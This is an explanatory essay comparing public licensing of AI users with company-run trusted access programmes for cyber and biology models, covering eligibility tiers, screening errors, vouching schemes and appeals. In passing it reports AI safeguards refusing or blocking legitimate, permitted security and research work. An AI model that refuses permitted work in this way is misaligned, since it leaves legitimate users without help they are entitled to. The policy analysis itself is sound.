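# Public licensing of AI users as an alternative to company control of access

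## What licensing the users of AI means

A user licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is permission from a public authority for a person or organisation to use a hazardous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could help a user cause severe harm but also has legitimate uses. Finding flaws in software is one such ability, since defenders can patch the flaws and intruders can exploit them. Designing proteins is another. Governments already license people who handle controlled drugs, explosives and dangerous pathogens. In AI, the companies that run the models, known as providers, mostly pick the users themselves, and few authors have proposed replacing this with a full public licence.

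In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described applying for vetted access. OpenAI's models refuse a good deal of security work that could serve an attack, and the company relaxes those refusals for users it has vetted. The researcher works for a large company but wanted to use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for private security research. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had approved the researcher for a similar scheme at once. At OpenAI, the identity check succeeded but the application failed. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team had been approved. The researcher suspects a software bug, which may well be right, but this is one person's account and OpenAI did not give a cause in its replies.

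Even individuals whom the companies approve get only limited access. OpenAI accepts individual applications only for the lower of its two tiers, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Only organisations can apply for the upper tier, which covers writing exploits and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points). Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can likewise reach only the lowest of three tiers, and the company reviews applicants for the highest together with the US government. In June 2026 the government briefly had a larger role. As O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI opened its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

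### Users, developers and models

Most writing about "AI licensing" since 2023 concerns licensing somebody other than the user. That year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The developer would hold the licence and remain free to choose its customers. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers disclose each model's size, training methods and known capabilities to a government office in confidence, and that deploying or using an unregistered model be unlawful. A user's only duty would be to avoid unregistered models.

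The debate of 2026 has mostly been about models too. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, attacked a reported plan for government approval of new models. The Obernolte-Trahan bill, defended in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, would license private verifiers who check models. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) is about certifying each AI system for each setting where someone wants to run it, such as a hospital. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses "licensing" for a provider's own customer tiers, which involve no public authority. At OpenAI, these tiers can depend on how much the customer has paid, from $5 to $1,000.

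Users have a minor place in discussions of AI licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, assesses the licensing of "AI models or actors" and notes that the actors may include people who use AI systems. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, would require anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system to study a course, pass an online test and show valid identification first. This would take perhaps five to twelve hours. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce them. Companies that deploy the systems would have to check that their customers hold a licence.

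That is a user licence in the legal sense the proposal adopts, because it permits an act that would otherwise be unlawful. But a course and a test screen out only people who lack knowledge, and a capable criminal would pass both. The proposal also expects the cheapest and most convenient issuers to win the most business. That would benefit applicants, but it is worrying if issuers are supposed to turn dangerous people away.

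Some objections from the older licensing debate also apply to users. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" and argues from the history of radio spectrum that licences enrich the firms that hold them. A user licence risks excluding customers, such as a small security firm that would have to compete using weaker tools than its licensed rivals. The essay's other objection, about open-weight models, applies almost unchanged. Anyone can download these models and run their trained parameters without the developer's permission or a licence check. A user licence can therefore control only capabilities that open-weight models do not yet match.

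### Five decisions

Arguments about who should control access tend to treat five separate decisions as one: which capabilities to restrict, what makes a user eligible, who judges each applicant, whether the provider must serve a licensed user, and who monitors use afterwards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers have, has separate steps for assessing a model's capabilities, selecting defenders and building the technical controls, but it leaves nearly all of the choices with the developer.

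Which capabilities to restrict is partly a technical question, and the answer changes with each model. OpenAI relaxes refusals for its lower tier on GPT-6 Sol but not on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. A statute that listed models by name would be out of date within months. An authority could instead name the ability, such as writing working exploits, and require providers to test which of their models have it.

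Eligibility criteria, such as a clean criminal record, a professional certificate or an employer with a security team, are easier to write into public rules. Whoever writes the rules need not judge the applicants. An AI provider could apply public criteria itself, as a shopkeeper does when asking for proof of age before selling alcohol. A public authority can also judge applicants. In June 2026 the US government decided which customers OpenAI could admit, while OpenAI continued to run and supply the model. If an authority judges applicants, the provider needs a credential, meaning proof of the licence that it can check before giving access.

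Advocates of public licensing most easily overlook the decisions about supply and monitoring. The provider is the natural party to watch for misuse because its own computers process every request, and Anthropic as a rule requires members of its programme to let it retain their data for this purpose. But a provider that monitors users can also cut them off. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If providers kept that right under a public licence, they could make a licence worthless the day after the authority granted it. The law could let the provider suspend access at once and let the authority decide whether the suspension stands.

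### Three senses of neutrality

People who want a public authority to choose who may use AI usually want the choice to be neutral, but they can mean three different things by "neutral".

One kind of equality is equal criteria on paper, meaning that the rules do not name favoured applicants or give some groups easier terms. OpenAI requires every individual applicant to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which is equal in this sense even if some people can afford these less easily than others. But its scheme is closed to some regions, which is unequal on paper whatever the reason.

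Another is equal treatment in practice, so that like cases get like answers. The researcher and the colleague on the same team got different answers. In August 2026 another user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that approved access had disappeared after more than a month, that support staff blamed a technical fault and advised reapplying, and that the new application came back "ineligible". OpenAI has acknowledged that an error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual accounts, and says that reapplying does not guarantee restored access. Forum threads are poor evidence of how often this happens, since people whose applications go smoothly seldom post. They do show that good criteria don't help an applicant when the process fails and nobody has the power to correct it.

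Neutrality can also mean independence from commercial and political interests. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was then opening a more permissive model to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and it is hard to see how any provider could do that without helping some firms against others. A provider may also have to judge a competitor or a large customer. Moving the decision to a government replaces those interests with others. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, while some of the president's allies were publicly blaming the company and its chief executive for making more scrutiny necessary. Nothing in O'Brien's report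 shows that the quarrel influenced the order, but a refused customer would have had no way to find out whether it did.

### Why equal treatment and screening conflict

Safety screening is a prediction, based on little evidence, about people who have mostly done nothing wrong yet. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and ten of them are dangerous. A check that catches nine in ten of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses one in twenty of the others would refuse nine dangerous people and about 500 honest ones, and would let one dangerous person through. Tightening the check to catch the tenth would usually mean refusing more honest people.

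Those 500 would not be a random sample either. Screeners rely on records, so they would be hardest on applicants whose records are short or unfamiliar, such as independent researchers, new firms and people from countries whose registries are hard to check. An earlier October 2026 version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Each reason has a sensible safety rationale but affects some countries and trades more than others. A strict rule against such distinctions would discard information that may be useful, but without any rule, screeners could justify prejudice as a concern about risk.

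Published criteria help honest applicants prepare, but they also help front organisations, which are set up to look legitimate so that their owners can obtain restricted goods or access. Secret criteria are harder to game, but a refused applicant cannot contest them. Some security measures avoid this conflict. Secure sign-in and identity checks, for example, make stolen accounts less useful to an attacker without requiring anyone to judge a user's nationality or motives.

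### Fixed criteria, discretion and the duty to serve

Licensing laws deal with this conflict mainly by setting how much judgment officials may use. Under a fixed-criteria licence, called "shall-issue" in US gun law, officials must grant the licence to anyone who meets the listed conditions. Under a discretionary, or "may-issue", licence, they may refuse based on their own judgment of need, character or public interest. Neither type is necessarily stricter, because a fixed list can be so demanding that hardly anyone qualifies, and a discretionary office can approve nearly everyone.

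Publishing the criteria for a licence does not make it a fixed-criteria licence. Anthropic lists the evidence that a penetration-testing firm should provide for the middle tier, such as a recognised accreditation, but adds that meeting the description "doesn't guarantee approval". OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is almost by definition a matter of opinion. Both companies exercise provider discretion, and a public office that copied their criteria word for word would be running a discretionary licence.

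*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the trade-off between fixed rules and discretion for rules built into AI chips. If the same rules bind everyone, whoever writes them cannot easily exert arbitrary power over one actor, but discretionary enforcement can respond to a particular actor's conduct that the chip cannot detect. Licensing people involves the same trade-off. An official bound to a list of conditions must license an applicant who meets them all, even one who has just posted threats against a hospital, unless the list has a clause for that. A broad clause about "reason to believe" that someone is dangerous would restore much of the official's discretion.

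Neither kind of licence obliges anyone to sell, just as a driving licence does not oblige a dealer to sell its holder a car. A duty to serve would legally oblige sellers to supply every eligible customer on equal terms, as common law required of innkeepers and carriers. OpenAI currently states that even a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to its scheme. Unless the law adds a duty to serve, the researcher could hold a public licence and still get the same unexplained refusal.

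The case against requiring every provider to honour the credential is stronger than it may look. A provider may have seen suspicious requests that the authority knows nothing about, and it may have to answer for the harm if it is made to supply someone it distrusts. Errors would also spread further, because an applicant who fooled the authority would gain access to every provider, whereas today they have to fool each one separately. However, a dangerous applicant may need access to only one provider, so separate checks protect less than their number suggests.

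### Questions for every licensing system

Five questions help compare systems as different as a pharmacy register and a company's web form. The first is who decides, and whether that person or body gains anything from the decision. The second is what evidence the applicant must provide, and whether the decider may use facts that the applicant never sees. The third is how long a decision takes, because a slow approval can be as bad as a refusal for someone racing to patch a flaw. Anthropic aims to answer in two days for its lowest tier and sets no target for its highest. The fourth is whether anyone outside the original decision can overturn it. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, but the same company decides again. The fifth is whether the licence guarantees supply or only allows the holder to ask a provider, who may still refuse.

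## Access programmes run by AI companies

A trusted access programme is a company scheme that gives vetted users a less restricted or more capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run one for cybersecurity, and OpenAI runs several for biology. The companies change the terms so often that a description can go out of date within weeks.

### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic initially chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, instead of releasing it generally. By April 2026 the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The company also gave access to more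 than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement gave nobody else a way to apply.

In June the company added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to decide whose software to fix first, but it leaves out almost every small organisation.

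In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. For the lowest tier, Defense Access, an individual shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to basic account security. Both describe their security work. Approved users get fewer refusals in work such as malware analysis and can use the current Mythos models. A vetted individual on a paid plan can now use successors to a model that only about 50 organisations had in April.

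Anthropic requires much more from applicants for the middle tier, Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks on systems. A company's in-house team needs proof of a serious security programme, such as ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year and pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices, and it can then admit up to 75 people. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers and is limited to 25 people.

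Glasswing's members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models. A new applicant must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and that Red Team Access is not enough for its work. Anthropic advises most infrastructure operators that they do not need the top tier for defence. Some early partners may therefore hold access that a similar organisation could not get if it applied today.

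### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI, by contrast, began with an automated identity check. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added further tiers for people willing to prove they work as defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. In May the company moved the scheme into a larger product line, Daybreak. It now calls the lower tier Daybreak Blue and the upper tier Daybreak Red. Organisations in the Red tier also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

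An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a physical security key and a second secure way of signing in. Turning on this protection disables password sign-in, and OpenAI warns that people who lose their keys and recovery codes may lose the account. The applicant must then pass an identity check, select the key to use with Daybreak and look up the result, which may still be a refusal. Applicants have to pay for the plan and key before they learn whether they qualify.

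An administrator submits a single application for the whole organisation. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the work it plans and the workspace it will use. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI describes the factors it weighs in general terms and does not list documents that would count as proof, so applicants have little guidance on what to prepare. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals may have Red access "as an exception" to its organisations-only rule.

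Ordinary Daybreak members may not use their access to serve customers. Security companies must join a partner programme to do so, which OpenAI expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Its members include Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Their customers benefit from the models but never get direct access to them. A firm applies by filling in a form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it considers the firm's plans a good fit. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* does not guarantee applicants a place or a timeline.

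### Biology and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's first scheme for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was the least open. Select institutions that already had a contract could ask their account representative for an application. The company now has a public form for organisations that want its general models to answer more biology questions, and a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-science research.

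OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to business customers in the United States in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in June. Labs at US universities have a separate route, through a principal investigator or lab lead, and there are further routes for government health and biodefence teams. OpenAI sorts approved organisations into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments. Research gives access to more capable models with different safeguards, and Discovery customers need another review to move to this tier.

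Vetting matters more in OpenAI's programme for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than in most others. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models, and it called trusted access the "primary safeguard". If OpenAI approves a front organisation by mistake, it therefore has to detect the misuse after it happens.

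Before approving applicants, OpenAI reviews whether they have a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, good research governance and the ability to control who uses it. It also runs business verification and compliance screening on non-government applicants. Under its published principles, the research must also have a "clear public benefit". This is harder to judge than an organisation's identity because much early research has no obvious benefit yet.

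### One application, step by step

A biotechnology company with ten employees that wants a general OpenAI model to help it develop a vaccine would use the form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

1. One employee applies as the company's contact, with a verifiable identity and the authority to act for the company. A scientist with no institution cannot get past this point.
2. The employee enters the company's OpenAI organisation number, or "N/A" if it has none.
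3. The company describes its research, which must fit its institutional mission. Vaccine development is among the uses OpenAI may approve, along with diagnostics, public-health work and supervised teaching. The company may then use its access only for the activities in its approved application, and it must report material changes.
4. The company attests to its internal controls. They include channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. At a company of ten, that person probably has another full-time job.
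5. It accepts the terms. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and it may change the terms by posting a new version on the form's web page.
6. The employee confirms that the answers are accurate and submits the form. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it decides and at any time while access lasts.

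Much of the vetting relies on applicants answering truthfully. A false answer is a breach of contract, which would worry an honest company with a reputation to lose more than a front organisation that plans to disappear. The programmes therefore have to rely mainly on identity and affiliation checks to catch deliberate deception.

If the company also wanted GPT-Rosalind, it would have to apply again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an employee signs in, selects the organisation, completes its verification, describes the research and submits the request. The applicant can track the request online. After OpenAI's reviews, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and prices and authorise activation before anyone can start work.

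The table gives the position in early December 2026, based on the companies' own programme pages except where it mentions forum users.

| Programme | Who may apply | Time to a decision | Number admitted | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Target of two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team (currently longer), none for Specialized | Not stated; Glasswing had about 200 organisations in June | Reapply after seven days; no promise of reasons or an outside appeal |
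| OpenAI's Daybreak | Organisations and governments; individuals for Blue | Not stated | Not stated | No appeal described; support staff told one forum user that none exists |
| OpenAI's biology form | Organisations | Not stated | Not stated | No reasons or appeal promised |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations worldwide; labs at US universities | Not stated | Not stated | Follow the decision notice or contact support |

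In every row the provider decides, except that the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier.

### The case for provider discretion

Providers know their models better than anyone else does. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on all but one of the company's tests of biological and chemical risk. The exception was virology troubleshooting, where it did worse than both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses far more computing power. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology. An official who restricted the "biology model" because of its name would have missed that a general model was better at the virology test. Providers' knowledge of their models is a reason for them to help decide which capabilities need restricting, but it does not help them judge whether an unfamiliar laboratory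 is honest.

AI companies can also see what users do. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, information about the account and customer, and sometimes a specialist's review to look for activity that does not fit the approved purpose. A licensing office that reviewed each application only once could not monitor use in this way. This is probably the best argument for leaving providers with substantial power, although it supports letting them suspend users more than letting them choose who gets access.

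AI companies can change their access rules quickly, which is an advantage when models change every few weeks. On 21 November 2026 Daybreak Blue did not reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. By 30 November it did, for Blue users inside organisations with Red approval. When Anthropic relaunched its programme in October, it was not accepting applications for customer-facing security products, but by December it was accepting some. A public body that had to consult before each change would struggle to keep up.

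The speed at which companies can change their rules also leaves users with little protection. Under OpenAI's biology terms, continued use counts as acceptance of whatever the company has posted. Anthropic published a list of reasons for turning organisations away in October, but had removed it from the page by early December. Anthropic may still apply all of those reasons, but new applicants would no longer find them there.

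Finally, a provider can argue that it should choose its users because it will be blamed if one of them causes a disaster. Its reputation would suffer, but the contracts shift part of the legal cost to customers. A biology customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties arising from the breach, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. Organisations in the cyber programme accept a similar clause, and OpenAI also removes the usual limits on what they might owe. Such a promise is worth little from a criminal group with no assets, so the provider still has good reason to screen carefully. OpenAI has less financial reason to screen a large customer that could pay, because the contract reduces what it would lose by wrongly approving one.

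### Customers, rivals and large institutions

The main objection to provider discretion is that applicants are often the provider's customers or competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI makes a similar point when it invites prospective partners to "create differentiated offerings".

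This conflict of interest could lead a provider to refuse a rival or go easy on a customer that spends heavily. Anthropic included Google, which develops competing models, in Glasswing's launch group, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft were also business partners, since they sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks appear in both Glasswing's launch group and OpenAI's partner programme. A smaller security vendor would have had to compete with them without access to the same tools.

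None of this shows that either company has made a biased decision. To detect bias, an outsider would need to compare successful applicants with similar ones who were rejected, and the programme pages do not provide those records. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. The suggestion covered the projects as a whole and did not commit the company to giving up decisions about access.

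The criteria also differ between companies in ways with no obvious basis in safety. A penetration-testing firm that wants to use a model for its clients can apply to Anthropic for approval of each service it sells. OpenAI would send the same firm to its partner programme, where OpenAI considers whether the firm's plans suit its own. These differences give a rejected applicant another place to try, but they also mean that a firm's access can depend on which company's models its tools already use.

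Larger applicants have an advantage at nearly every step. A large company already has an ISO certificate, managed devices and staff who can fill in forms. Anthropic lets small testing firms without a well-known accreditation instead show a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. This is reasonable, but a talented researcher working alone still cannot reach the tier. In biology, OpenAI's form is open only to organisations, and how a university lab can get access to GPT-Rosalind depends partly on whether the university is in the United States.

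Both companies have tried to offset the advantage with money. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. These sums may matter a lot to a volunteer project, but they only lower the price of using a model, and applicants for OpenAI's credits are not guaranteed access to one.

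### The burden on legitimate users

The programme pages do not show how many honest applicants the companies refuse or how long applicants wait on average. Anthropic gives target review times and admits that Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. While applicants wait for a higher tier, it gives them any lower tier they qualify for. OpenAI conceded in its early life-science programme that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but it did not quantify this.

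Applicants' experiences vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, published one researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon, under the older version of the programme. This contrasts with the OpenAI applicants who lost access or failed without an explanation. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users' permitted security work in every tier while it tries to reduce false alarms.

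## Proposals for public vetting of AI users

Proposals for vetting AI users range from voluntary checks by developers to a law that would ban the use of advanced models without a licence. They differ in how much control they would take from the provider over the five decisions about access, which range from choosing which capabilities to restrict to monitoring use. Most propose much less than a full public licence, and none would require a provider to serve users approved by a public body. The most detailed proposals concern biology, where many scientists already need a committee's approval before starting certain experiments.

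### Checks by developers and shared platforms

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) leaves every decision to the people who build or host a tool, but suggests common criteria for them to apply. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers AI tools that make predictions or designs from biological data, and sorts them into four risk levels. The checks depend on the risk level and on whether the user downloads the whole model or sends requests to a copy on the host's servers, where the host can watch for misuse and keep safeguards in place.

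| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes from many species, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
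| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A developer would check whether someone is identifiable and legitimate by automatically verifying an email address or phone number, then looking for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer would call the applicant or inspect government identification, and look for publications, conference participation or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the developer would ask for evidence such as grant documents, and might contact someone else at the institution who knows about the work. Even these checks are less strict than those synthetic DNA companies often require for high-risk orders, which can include a signature from the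 customer's biosafety officer.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-resourced institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than software to weigh the evidence. But the framework also calls for platforms to apply their criteria transparently and consistently, which is hard to combine with flexibility. A reviewer who may accept a "reasonable explanation" in place of publications can admit a capable scientist from a new laboratory in Ghana, but can also approve a colleague's friend just as easily. Flexibility would be safer if reviewers had to record why they made each exception, so that somebody could compare the cases later.

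Small laboratories rarely have staff to spare for checking users, so Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would host many tools and vet the users of all of them. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, legal support and vetting procedures to run one. Others thought that some foreign users and developers would find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. A government platform would hold a list of who was studying what, and a later administration could use it for purposes other than safety.

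*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes how academic promotion discourages scientists from restricting access to their models. The author sits on promotion committees that reward scientists for releasing code and models openly. Most of these committees would give less credit for a model that only vetted users can reach, and the laboratory would also have to pay to host it for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. That would help with the hosting bill, but a young scientist seeking tenure would still have good reason to put the model online for everyone.

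### Vouching by research institutions

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose moving the judgement of individual applicants from the provider to the institutions where the applicants work. They argue that nobody can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be harmful, and that software that compares designs with known pathogens necessarily misses novel ones. They think it is easier to judge whether the user deserves trust. They base their proposal on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities, refuse people on sanctions lists and then watch for suspicious transactions.

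A researcher would apply to their own university, hospital or company laboratory. The institution would confirm the applicant's identity and role, assess the proposed use and check government exclusion lists, which cover sanctioned people, terrorist groups and organisations under export restrictions. The host of the AI tool would grant access if it trusted the institution, then screen the tool's outputs and look for patterns that did not fit the declared research. Somebody developing an influenza vaccine might well generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences from somebody who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer look. A person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone.

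The host would still have a good deal of discretion, because it would choose which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the host might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, federal research funding, a good compliance record or an existing relationship with the host. The last criterion could easily favour the host's customers. The host could also avoid serving an approved researcher by declining to trust the researcher's institution. The institution would judge the applicant, but the host would still make the other four decisions.

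Platforms would also share exclusion lists. If one revoked a user's access for misuse, the others would see the user's name, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for everyone there. Sharing lists would stop banned users from moving to a competitor and make platforms less afraid of losing business by revoking access. However, one company's mistake could also shut someone out of the whole field. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review deadlines to whoever implements the scheme, which is a serious gap because a listing could end a research career.

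### Whether vouching is neutral

Independent researchers could get access only if an institution sponsored them. The sponsor would vet the researcher, take responsibility for continuing oversight and risk its own standing if something went wrong. For example, an outsider might ask a university with 300 approved users to sponsor them. The outsider would get most of the benefit if all went well, but the university might lose access for all 300 users if the outsider misused the tool. A cautious administrator would therefore refuse almost everyone who didn't have a professor willing to argue for them.

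Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as an "additional signal of perceived risk". That seems wrong in many cases, since an institution may be too busy or may never have heard of the applicant. If hosts read such refusals as warnings, researchers with few contacts would look more dangerous with each refusal.

In biology, there is a reasonable case for restricting access to people who work in institutions. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that can design agents with pandemic potential, just as they should not work unsupervised with live pathogens. Most designs also need laboratory testing before they are useful. The case is much weaker in cybersecurity, where independent researchers do a lot of useful work on open-source software and need little more than a computer.

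Laboratories in poorer countries would face a different obstacle. An American host can easily check for US federal funding as a sign of oversight, but a good laboratory in Bangladesh may have no such funding and may answer to a national regulator that the host knows nothing about. The host could accept equivalent evidence, but it would often be easier to leave the laboratory off its list. The bias that Carter and Butchello describe could therefore enter both when the host chooses which institutions to trust and when an institution chooses whom to endorse.

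Institutions may also be too lenient with their own staff. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry that self-regulation by bodies such as institutional biosafety committees gives too much authority to people who are not objective about the research they oversee. Vouching could therefore make access too easy for a senior professor and too hard for an unknown applicant, even if both submitted the same project.

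Carter and Butchello's criteria are easier for outsiders to meet, since they accept membership of a relevant group and allow other evidence from people without publications. A public sponsor of last resort, such as a national academy of sciences, could also assess people whom no institution will endorse. Without such a provision, vouching mostly ensures equal treatment only among people at established institutions.

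### A safe harbour for developers

A government can influence access without judging any applicants. The guide to giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers in AI tools suggests that governments offer developers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met set conditions. The safe harbour is part of a scheme for security researchers, in which most users would get a model that blocks requests to write proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates that a flaw is real). Vetted researchers could use the restricted features, but they would have to prove their identity at sign-up and at each use, and might have to accept more detailed logging.

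The guide suggests that the scheme could serve tens of thousands of skilled people. It adds that developers could be liable for harm from misuse, so they may hesitate to open it so widely without explicit approval from policymakers. A government could therefore specify a range of capabilities and protect developers who offer them with appropriate safeguards. The guide also proposes protection for independent researchers who use the tools for security work.

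A legal safe harbour would give the government a say in which capabilities to restrict and how to safeguard them, but the developer would still choose its users. A developer that refuses small applicants because it fears a lawsuit might start to accept them, but one that refuses a rival for commercial reasons could still do so. Developers might also do only the minimum that the safe harbour required, since extra checks would cost money and bring no further legal protection.

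The guide acknowledges that limiting tools to governments and large organisations could exclude smaller ones, and that favouring some defenders may raise competition problems. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, describes a related problem for people who test the models. Companies forbid some tests of whether users can manipulate a model into helping with threats to national security. They can also restrict the accounts of people who attempt these tests, so protection from lawsuits is of limited use to researchers who lose access.

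### Federal vetting for the riskiest models

Feldman and colleagues also set out ways for the US government to take part. The mildest would leave the vetting to institutions but require them to do it properly. Agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could make this a condition of research grants, probably without new legislation, and the government's standards institute could write technical standards. Grant conditions would not apply to a private company that takes no federal money.

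Their most ambitious option is for the government to vet individual researchers. An existing agency or a dedicated new unit could do this, for example within the Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government could also keep a registry of high-risk models. It could secure compliance through statute, funding conditions or agreements, for instance with federal contractors. Hosts would continue to monitor what users do.

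The authors think federal vetting would probably be the hardest of their options to implement, because it would need dedicated funding, infrastructure and administrative capacity for as long as it ran. To keep the work manageable, they would limit it to people who want the models that formal risk assessments rate as riskiest. Research institutions could still evaluate applicants first, and federal officials would then review those evaluations. The authors compare their general approach to the US programme for dangerous pathogens, in which the government sets the rules and screens people while institutions control daily access. Despite their doubts, they think federal vetting would provide the most rigorous safeguards of any option they consider.

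Feldman and colleagues allow for the government to vet researchers independently or together with institutions. If officials reviewed only people whom an institution had already endorsed, they could catch a university that was too lenient with its own staff, but they would never see independent researchers it had turned away. Letting researchers apply directly to the government would solve that problem but give officials much more work.

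The government would take over part of the vetting and could decide which models needed it. However, the proposal does not require hosts to admit researchers the government has cleared. A company could therefore demand federal clearance and still apply its own criteria.

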